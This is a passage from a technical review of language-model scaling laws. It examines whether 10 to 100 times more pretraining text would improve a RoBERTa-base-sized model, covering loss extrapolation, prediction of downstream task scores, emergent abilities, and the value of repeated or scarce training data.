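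The formulas disagree partly because D means different things in them. Kaplan and colleagues let a model reread its corpus until the loss on held-out text stopped falling, so their D is the amount of unique text. Hoffmann's models saw less than one full pass, so D in that formula is both unique text and tokens seen. RoBERTa-base saw about 2.1 trillion tokens, counting repeats. If models learned as much from repeated tokens as from new ones, its loss could fall by at most 0.15 nats under Hoffmann's constants and 0.06 under the refit. Models learn less from repeated text, so the room for improvement lies between these figures and the ones in the first table. This fits the RoBERTa experiments, in which longer training accounted for most of the gain in scores.

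The predicted gain also depends on how a formula combines model size and amount of text. *Skaling* (2026) uses Hoffmann's exponents but links size and text much as Kaplan's formula does. On one large grid of training runs, this linked formula had less than half the error of Hoffmann's when extrapolating to more text. The two were nearly equal on the longest extrapolations from the full grid, but the linked formula did much better when fitted to a sparser set of runs. The gain from more text therefore probably depends on model size, and the 0.15 to 0.21 nats in the first table may be too high for a model as small as RoBERTa-base.

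#### How much a model can store

A model's storage capacity sets a second limit, and this is easiest to see when model size is fixed. Hestness and colleagues trained speech-recognition models on increasing amounts of audio. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. The larger model was 3.5 times the size and could use about five times as much data. Each fixed-size translation model also followed a power law down to its own constant error.

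Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this limit for facts by training generative models on synthetic ones, and found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. For RoBERTa-base that would be 250 million bits, or about 31 megabytes, compared with 160 gigabytes of training text. If a typical fact is one of 1,000 equally likely answers, it takes about 10 bits, so the model could hold at most 25 million such facts. It would hold fewer in practice, because it also has to store grammar and word meanings.

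If the late rise in understanding scores comes from learning rare facts, this limit would cap the gains from a larger corpus. It does not apply in the same way to a growing preference for meaningful features over superficial ones, because that changes how the model uses what it has stored.

### How accurately researchers can extrapolate loss

The best predictions of loss are very accurate. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of an open project's models, describes a forecast, registered before training, that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The team based it on small models that took 300 times less computation. At a loss of 2 nats, an error of 0.2% is 0.004 nats, far less than the gains in the tables above. However, the test used roughly 24 tokens per parameter, and the forecast for a model of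 RoBERTa's size requires thousands.

*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that case. Developers often train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three web corpora, with up to 640 tokens per parameter. One set of models had 154 million parameters, close to the size of RoBERTa-base, and was trained on up to 99 billion tokens.

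At each fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they plotted the removable part of the loss (the part above E) against computation. On logarithmic axes the lines for different ratios were nearly parallel, so training small models for longer shifted the line but barely changed its slope. They fitted a formula to five small runs and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. Training that model took 300 times more computation than the five runs together.

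A model with 125 million parameters reaches 3,200 tokens per parameter at 400 billion tokens and 32,000 at 4 trillion, which are 5 and 50 times the highest ratio that Gadre and colleagues tried. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) includes a test at about 2,000 tokens per parameter, with a model that started at 15 million parameters. The paper's formula for further training of models that have already seen a great deal of text predicted that models given less text at first would eventually overtake the others. The researchers found no clear evidence of this, and they expect the formula to fail at extremely large token counts. They suggest adding a limit to the formula on how many tokens a model can usefully learn from in the first stage.

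#### When the law bends

A formula without a floor can give very inaccurate predictions. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests predictions on Pythia, a family of open generative models. A plain power law fitted to the smaller models predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. On a test of guessing a passage's last word, adding a floor cut the average prediction error from 22% to 6%. For a second version of the family, trained on text with duplicates removed, it cut the error from 22% to 10%.

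A formula with a floor can still extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) re-examines Hoffmann's results and shows that the formula describes them well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the runs that used less computation, it predicts the larger runs poorly, and the predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a related problem. When they fitted separate straight lines to the low, middle and high parts of their best results on logarithmic axes, the slopes differed. They took this as a sign that the best model for a very large computing budget might be even smaller than they had estimated, and therefore trained on more text.

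Uncertainty also grows the further a curve is extrapolated. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent matters more with each further tenfold step, and that having to estimate the loss floor adds uncertainty. A change in the training method or the mix of text can also change the curve. The successful predictions came from families of models trained with one consistent recipe, whereas the MiniBERTas and RoBERTa-base were trained with different recipes.

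Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their own laws would stop holding. One power law predicted loss from the amount of computation, and another from the amount of text. Because their recipe added so little text as computation grew, the first law eventually predicted a lower loss than the second allowed. The two met at about 1 trillion parameters, 1 trillion tokens and 1.7 nats, though the scale could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They suggested that at this point a model might have learned all the reliable information in text. The forecast's range of 0.4 to 4 trillion tokens includes that point, but the calculation relies on the recipe that Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected.

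### Why power laws arise and where they might end

A theory of why loss follows a power law could show when the law stops being reliable. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws. One family of explanations starts from the observation that some facts and skills appear in text more often than others. Marcus Hutter studied a simple learner that memorises whatever it has seen. Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with those most often needed to predict text.

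Suppose the kth most common piece accounts for a share of text proportional to 1 / k^(1 + s), where s is positive. A model learns a piece once it has appeared enough times in the training text. With D tokens of text, the model learns every piece down to a rank proportional to D^(1 / (1 + s)). The unlearned pieces then account for a share of text proportional to D^(−s / (1 + s)), which is a power law. If the model instead has plenty of text but can store only a number of pieces proportional to N, the unlearned share is proportional to N^(−s).

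Both exponents depend on s, so one can be used to predict the other. If the text exponent β is s / (1 + s), the size exponent α should be β / (1 − β). Hoffmann's β of 0.28 implies an α of 0.39, not far from the fitted 0.34. The refit's β of 0.366 implies an α of 0.58, but the fitted value is 0.35, with a standard error of 0.02. The simplest version of the theory therefore does not fit the better set of constants. The theory could still be broadly right if the number of pieces a model can hold grows more slowly than its parameter count.

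The theory implies that individual pieces can be learned suddenly even though the average loss falls smoothly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examines this by splitting the loss into contributions from individual tokens. The smooth curve could come from general training dynamics, from every token improving along its own power law, or from different tokens being learned at different times. The title suggests the last explanation, which this theory requires.

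Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, also locates the cause in the data but does not divide knowledge into pieces. Natural text and images contain a few strong statistical patterns and a very long tail of weaker ones, whose strength falls off as a power law. A network learns the strong patterns first and the weak ones more slowly. The exponent of the learning curve then depends on the data, and a better network design lowers the whole curve without changing the exponent. Similarly, Hestness and colleagues had found that two quite different designs improved at almost the same rate with more text.

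The two theories suggest that the curve ends at different points. If models learn separate pieces, a model of fixed size stops improving when it runs out of capacity, and a larger one stops when additional text contains no new pieces. On Millidge's account, the curve keeps its slope as long as the strength of successive patterns in the text keeps falling at the same rate, so a different kind of text could make the curve steeper or flatter. For a model with 125 million parameters, size is probably the first limit under either theory.

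## From lower loss to better task scores

Increasing a 125-million-parameter model's training text from 40 billion to 400 billion tokens should lower its pretraining loss by 0.15 to 0.21 nats. Forecasting task scores requires converting that drop into points. Researchers can do this fairly well for the average of many tasks, but their predictions for single tasks often miss by several points, and on some tasks the score does not follow the loss at all.

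### Predicting a score in two stages

Researchers usually predict a larger model's task scores in two stages. They first fit a formula, such as Hoffmann's, that predicts loss from model size and amount of text. They then fit a second curve relating small models' scores to their losses, and read off the score at the loss the formula predicts for the larger model.

Gadre and colleagues used this curve for the second stage:

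error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss on held-out web text, the error is the share of questions a model gets wrong, and ε, k and γ come from the fit. They fitted the formula to six models with 11 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, which took 20 times more computation than the six together. Averaged over 17 tasks, including BoolQ and COPA, the prediction was within 0.05% of the true error. That precision depended heavily on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. When they left it out of the second fit, the prediction was off by 10.6%.

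Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short scene, the predicted error was off by 26% for a model trained on one web corpus and by 82% for a model trained on another. If the true error rate were 30%, a miss of 82% would be about 25 percentage points. Averages across tasks are easier to predict because misses in opposite directions cancel out.

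In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict scores on individual tasks. They replaced the loss on general text with a task loss, which measures how well the model predicts the words of the correct answer. For a HellaSwag question about a woman trying to bathe a dog, the task loss covers only the correct ending, "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". Their second-stage curve is S-shaped, starting near the score for guessing and rising towards 100% as the task loss falls.

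Researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 training tokens per parameter. They used these to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took about 1% of the computation used for the two larger models. The table shows how many percentage points each prediction was from the actual accuracy.

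| Task | Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
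| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated more between successive saved copies. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted from the loss on general web text instead, the ARC-Challenge errors fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but the predictions for HellaSwag, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA got worse. Before training the large models, a forecaster could not have known for certain which loss to use for each task.

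The second stage can also magnify a small error in the first. Bhagia and colleagues tried a third kind of loss, which also takes the wrong answers into account. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 nats corresponded to guessing and 0.65 nats to 83% accuracy. At that rate, an error of 0.01 nats in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about 8 points.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta extrapolated much further to predict the ARC-Challenge accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. It first related the loss on correct answers to the amount of computation, using models trained with up to 10²² arithmetic operations, and then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times more than the largest run in the first fit, and the prediction was only slightly too low. However, the second fit also included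 older Llama 2 models trained with more computation than the small runs, so it extrapolated less far than the first. The published result covers only ARC-Challenge, the task that Bhagia and colleagues predicted least accurately.

### What the ladder implies for the forecast

The smallest ladder model is closest to the forecast's starting point. It has 190 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary vectors, and its longest run used 38 billion tokens, close to RoBERTa's 40 billion tokens of unique text. Bhagia and colleagues' fitted formulas give the following accuracies for a model of that size.

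| Tokens seen | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 45% | 65% | 30% |
| 400 billion | 54% | 69% | 33% |
| 4 trillion | 60% | 72% | 35% |

Rounding in the published constants could shift each score by several points, and the bottom row assumes about 21,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ladder's maximum, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the exact scores. A hundred times more text adds about 15 points on HellaSwag and 5 on MMLU, because the model is on the steep part of the HellaSwag curve but still near the bottom of the MMLU curve. Whether the improvement is "substantial" therefore depends as much on the task as on the amount of text.

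These models are also generative and choose an answer without fine-tuning, so the same fall in loss could affect the scores of fine-tuned encoders differently.

### How a lower loss can leave accuracy unchanged

Accuracy has a floor. On a question with four choices, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and it stays there until it has learned enough to prefer the right answer. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, correct for this with the rescaled accuracy

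Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 40% on a four-choice task gives a Q of only 0.2. The correction makes tasks comparable, but it cannot reveal learning that has not yet changed any answers.

Scoring rules with a threshold can make gradual learning look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model has to write a ten-token answer and gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 lowers the loss by 0.18 nats per token but raises the success rate only from 0.1% to 0.6%. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 lifts the success rate from 11% to 35%, and raising it to 0.99 lifts it to 90%.

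In multiple-choice tasks, the wrong answers cause a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Scoring starts with the log probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. The researchers convert this to a probability, divide it by the total probability of all the listed answers, and count the question as right if the correct answer has the largest share.

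Suppose the probability a model gives to the correct answer doubles from 2% to 4%. The loss on that answer falls by 0.69 nats, a large improvement. But if the probability of one wrong answer rises from 1% to 5% at the same time, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one. The loss on the correct answer does not measure the wrong answer's probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and training computation. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log probability of the correct answer. Only about 40% did once they divided by the probabilities of the listed answers, and the correlations were weaker still when they used accuracy. The same ordering held on most of the other benchmarks. To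 predict a multiple-choice score well, a researcher therefore needs to predict the probabilities of specific wrong answers too.

### Most tasks did not follow a simple curve

Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one small model scored 10 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues went back to all 46. Apart from the 18, or 39%, that improved smoothly and predictably, they sorted the tasks into five groups:

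- inverse, where scores fall as the loss improves
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction
- noisy, where scores improve but scatter widely
- trendless, where scores show no clear direction
- breakthrough, where scores stay low and then rise suddenly

CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in these results, and CommonsenseQA is one of the 17 tasks whose average score Gadre and colleagues predicted closely. A prediction of an average can therefore be accurate even when one of the tasks follows no simple curve.

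Lourie and colleagues also showed that the result of a comparison can depend on which text is used to measure the loss, even when the models and their task scores are identical. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same curve when the loss was measured on held-out C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to score much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the loss was measured on C4 text, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

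Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre and colleagues' study and a second study, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, which used some of the same pretraining corpora. Three of the ten had visibly different curves in the two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first study but improved smoothly in the second. The studies differed in model design, prompts and question format, and the first used a version of CommonsenseQA with fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues left another task, Social IQa, out of their analysis because its answer labels were incorrect in the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their tests.

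The 39% figure comes from one set of models, many of them too small to do well on the harder tasks. It would probably change with larger models, so it is not a general success rate for predictions. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed biases the two studies share. They describe predictions as unreliable under current practice, but think better measurement and fitting could overcome some of the problems.

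#### BoolQ and the range of losses

BoolQ, one of the five tasks behind the New York University forecast, showed no apparent trend in the second study. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the models' losses covering too narrow a range. The upward trend was easier to see in Gadre's models, whose losses covered a wider range.

The 2021 BoolQ curve covered a wide range of losses, from about 4.9 nats for the best MiniBERTa at 1 million words to 1.3 for the best at 1 billion. The forecast covers only a few tenths of a nat. BoolQ scores could therefore look flat across the forecast even if the relationship between loss and accuracy had not changed, so a flat result would be weak evidence of saturation.

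BoolQ scores are also unusually noisy. Across the last ten saved copies of the largest ladder model, BoolQ accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 for MMLU. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ out of their main results for this reason.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, especially when the change is sudden. A sudden change is a sharp break in the learning curve, so a curve fitted to earlier points cannot reliably predict it.

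Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors argued in 2023 that scoring rules cause many of these jumps. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they wrote that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change. In the ten-token example, the success rate appears to leap even though the probability of each token rises gradually.

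Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested saved copies of models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the answers. All three improved only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not create the jump. The results don't rule out competition from wrong answers as a cause, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of those answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that switching to it did not restore predictability.

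*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where jumps seem to survive a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also criticises a test for emergence that divides the total rise in score by the typical step between models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10. The result is 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the score rises 70 points in the last step.

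Chance in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers and tested on longer sums than those in training. Results from runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into separate clusters, even when scored by a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token, instead of exact match. If an understanding task behaves like this, a single model, such as the one at 30 billion words, is not enough to tell a real jump from a lucky run.

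The clearest jump within the forecast's range comes from the question format. Bhagia and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the full answers, and those scores rose gradually. When they listed the answers in the prompt and asked for a letter, such as A or B, their two large models scored at about chance at first and then improved rapidly. The rise came at about 70,000 training steps (roughly 290 billion tokens) for the smaller model and 20,000 steps (roughly 170 billion tokens) for the larger. Each model improved at nearly the same point on every task.

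The model probably learned to match an answer with its letter, which let it use knowledge it already had, since it is unlikely to have learned science, social reasoning and everyday physics at the same moment. Nobody could have predicted the jump in letter-format scores from a curve that ended at 40 billion tokens, even though scores in the other format improved steadily on the same questions.

### Scores that fall and then recover

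In inverse scaling, task scores get worse as models improve at predicting text. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that some of these declines later reverse, giving a U-shaped curve. In 2023, Ian McKenzie and colleagues published 11 inverse-scaling tasks from a public competition. When Jason Wei and colleagues tested larger models on these tasks, scores on six fell and then rose, and only four still declined steadily.

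One of the competition tasks, called hindsight neglect, describes a bet and asks whether taking it was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds, not on whether the person won. In the solved examples that come first, every good bet happens to win and every bad one happens to lose, so a model could judge by either the odds or the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, apparently because they were better at picking up the wrong rule. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed this trend.

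Warstadt and colleagues' test of grammatical and surface features had the same kind of design. A temporary fall in a task score can therefore mean that a model has learned a misleading rule but not yet when to ignore it. More text may correct this, but the falling part of the curve doesn't show how much more would be needed.

### Predicting scores directly from computation

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are the best-known successes. The company predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted a score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average log pass rate of smaller models and extrapolated to a thousand times more computation. Averaging log pass rates avoids a hard threshold, because a problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts counts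 differently from one it solves once in 1,000. Results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale even as the average improved.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, cite Lourie's paper as an example of the view that task scores are unreliable, and they challenge that view. They skip the loss and predict the rescaled accuracy, Q, directly from the computation, C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each task. The researchers tested the formula in 130 training runs with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. On larger held-out models, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for the two-stage methods. The researchers attribute the difference to errors that build up from one stage to the next.

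Bhagia and colleagues had instead found that their one-step formula did worse than their two-step method. The number of constants may explain the disagreement. Their one-step formula had seven, compared with two in the Apple formula. They fitted the seven constants to the final results of 16 models, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted formula did not depend on model size at all.

The Apple results only partly address Lourie's criticism. The held-out models used at most 6.7 times more computation than the largest ones in the fit. The average error was 4.7% across all twelve benchmarks and reached 13% on one coding test. The researchers also left out scores less than 5 points above chance, where the fits are unstable, and kept the text mixture and training recipe fixed. Scores were fairly predictable under those conditions, but RoBERTa-base and the MiniBERTas do not meet them.

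A second version of their formula separates model size, N, from the amount of text, D:

−ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

Its average error on held-out runs was 6.4%. If only D grows, the first term stays the same, so accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%, just as loss approaches a floor in Hoffmann's formula.

### Learned predictors

Hu and colleagues, including Lourie and two of his co-authors on the 39% paper, worked on a possible remedy. Instead of looking for a single formula, they trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict learning curves from examples. They trained it on 144 pretraining runs, each scored on 66 tasks. Its inputs are the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text.

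On the remaining 80% of each run, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to loss. The fitted curve had the advantage of using the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that uses the history of scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Adding only the average loss to the history of scores did not help.

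NeuNeu also gives a range for each prediction. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the actual scores contained 77.6%, so they were only slightly too narrow. Another method did better than NeuNeu on only one of ten standard tasks, BoolQ. NeuNeu's average error there was 5.3 points, compared with 5.2 for a curve with a break and 7.0 for predicting the average score from the training data.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, still fitted a curve, but to a more relevant measure than the loss. They gave a model a written solution to a task and recorded, at each token, how highly the model ranked the next token and how uncertain it was. From this they calculated 80 candidate measures, and for each task chose the one that extrapolated best within the early part of training.

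Their test resembles the forecast because both keep the model's size fixed while the amount of text grows. They used saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from the first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.4 points across ten tasks, compared with 5.9 for a curve fitted to loss and 5.5 for one fitted to computation.

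The new measure gave the best prediction on only five of the ten tasks. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the curve fitted to computation was almost exactly right. On ARC-Easy it missed by 4.9 points, while the curve fitted to loss missed by 0.1. On BoolQ the errors were 3.7 points with the new measure, 3.4 with computation and 11.1 with loss. All these results come from a single training run of a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the same curves hold for models of other sizes.

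## When additional text is repeated, near-duplicate or synthetic

The forecast concerns 10 to 100 times more text, but additional text helps a model only if it contains something new. In 2020, developers could still find that much unused text on the web. The largest training runs have much less unused text left to add. When new text runs short, developers repeat what they have, accept near-duplicate documents, or generate text with another model. All three help less than the same amount of new text, and estimates of how much less vary widely.

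### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much usable text people have made public. Their central figure, published by the research institute Epoch AI, is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It excludes text too poor for training and allows for training on the same text several times, so it is not a count of unique tokens. They expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers train models on much more text than is usual for their size.

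The estimate depends heavily on what counts as usable text. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier figure of about 9 trillion tokens of high-quality text.

On either figure, the forecast's range was within reach. Its upper end, 4 trillion tokens, is just over 1% of the 300 trillion. There is much less room for the same increases from today's largest corpora. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its Llama 4 models on up to 40 trillion tokens. Ten times that is 400 trillion, more than the central estimate of the stock, and a hundred times is 4,000 trillion, four times the top of the interval.

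New writing will not close the gap soon. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth rates of 3% a year for web text and 300% a year for the computation used in pretraining. At those rates, computation grows tenfold in less than two years and web text in about 78 years.

### The value of a repeated token

The best-known formula for repeated text comes from Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They assume that each further pass over a corpus is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives, to a good approximation,

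D′ = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of passes. D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much in a single pass. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Muennighoff and colleagues obtained R* = 15.4 from 182 training runs, with models of 7 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 500 passes. At this R*, each pass is worth about 94% of the one before.

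Four passes over a corpus are then as useful as one pass over fresh text 3.7 times its size, and 16 passes are as useful as one pass over fresh text 10.6 times its size. The limit is 16.4 times, however often the corpus is repeated. There is good evidence that a few passes are nearly as useful as the same amount of fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once.

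RoBERTa-base was trained on its 40 billion tokens about 50 times, so R is 49 and the effective data are 630 billion tokens. If all 2.1 trillion tokens in the run had been fresh text, the effective data would have been only 3.3 times as large. The table applies the formula to the forecast's range, first with the training length fixed and then with the number of passes fixed.

| Unique text | Effective data at 2.1 trillion tokens seen | Effective data at 50 passes |
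|---|---|---|
| 40 billion tokens | 0.63 trillion | 0.63 trillion |
| 400 billion tokens | 1.9 trillion | 6.3 trillion |
| 4 trillion tokens | 2.1 trillion | 63 trillion |

If training length stays the same, ten times more text triples the effective data, and the next tenfold increase adds only about 11%. With the loss constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to C4, the full hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.035 nats. With the same constants, the first tenfold increase alone lowers the loss by 0.15 nats for models that read everything once. To get ten times more effective data from ten times more text, developers would also have to train ten times longer.

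#### Encoders seem to tolerate repetition better

The formula is based only on generative models, and RoBERTa's results fit it poorly. The larger RoBERTa gained far less on GLUE from ten times more text than from training five times longer. By the formula, the original run had 65 billion effective tokens, the run with more text about 320 billion and the longest run 630 billion, so the added text should have helped more than the longer training. GLUE scores are noisy and the new text came from different sources, which weakens the comparison, but the results suggest that RoBERTa lost less from repetition than the formula implies.

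One likely reason is that RoBERTa's training program hides a new random selection of tokens each time it presents a passage, so a repeated passage is a slightly different exercise. A generative model, by contrast, predicts the same tokens from the same context on every pass.

Xue and colleagues tested repetition in T5, which also learns by filling in masked text. They trained one model on a single pass through 34 billion tokens and another on 256 passes through 134 million tokens. The second model was less accurate at predicting masked tokens (61.7% compared with 64.6%), and after fine-tuning on SQuAD its F1 score was 88.1 instead of 90.0. By Muennighoff's formula, the second model had about a sixteenth as much effective data, so a loss of 1.9 F1 points is modest.

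Masking does not fully remove the problem. In the same experiments, repetition harmed larger models more. T5-XL did worse with 134 million tokens than the smaller T5-Large did with 537 million, although T5-XL used more computation. Replacing web text with Wikipedia did not help, but using a larger corpus did. A model trained on 537 million tokens repeated 256 times showed no such decline. RoBERTa's corpus was about 75 times larger than that and was repeated far fewer times.

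### When repetition does harm

In Muennighoff's formula, a further pass over the data may not lower the loss, but it never raises it. In practice, a model that reads a small corpus too often overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise the corpus and its loss on held-out text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this too, but left most of those runs out of the fit, reasoning that a developer could stop training sooner.

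Kim and colleagues studied how much generative models could learn from a fixed corpus if computation were unlimited. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, increasing the model size and the number of passes over the text. With standard settings, both increases eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much of the harm came from setting weight decay too low. Weight decay continually shrinks a model's parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With the settings tuned for each model size, larger models always did better, and the fitted curve approached a loss of 3.43 nats as model size increased towards infinity.

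Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 projected for one infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times more text to match the loss their best method approaches as both the size and the number of models increase. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

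Developers can therefore get some of the benefit of five times more text by training better on the text they have. The researchers calculated the figure of 5.17 by comparing limits they had extrapolated from fitted curves. Their corpus of 200 million tokens is very small, though their fits predict a similar saving in text for larger ones.

#### A formula with a penalty

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting into the loss formula. They trained hundreds of generative models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their formula is

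L = E + A / N^α + B / (U · (1 + R))^β + P · R · N / U

The first three terms are Hoffmann's formula, with every repeated token counted as new. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repeats, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N / U. The constant P measures how easily a particular training method overfits. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, which supports Kim's finding. But strong weight decay raised the loss of models trained on their text only once, so it helps only when developers repeat the text enough.

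For developers with additional computation but a fixed corpus, Muennighoff and colleagues favour smaller models and more passes over the text, whereas Lovelace and colleagues favour larger models and fewer passes. One test compared their formulas using 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of computation. The model that followed Muennighoff's formula had 950 million parameters, trained for 7 passes and reached a perplexity of 19.3. The one that followed Lovelace's had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for 3 passes and reached a better perplexity of 17.7.

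Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants for fresh text, which Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann's experiments on C4 instead of fitting them to their own runs. Those constants explained 71% of the variation among the team's single-pass runs, while refitted constants explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the Muennighoff data supported Lovelace and colleagues' advice.

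The penalty should be tiny for RoBERTa-base, which has one parameter for every 320 unique tokens. Even after 49 repeats, R · N / U is only 0.15, compared with 8 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained for five passes over 500 million tokens.

#### Masked and next-token training compared

If masking protects a model against overfitting, masked models should do best when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reaches that conclusion for masked diffusion language models. Autoregressive models predict the next token.

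Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with stronger weight decay. For models with 257 million parameters, they found the following losses in nats:

| Weight decay | Next-token model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

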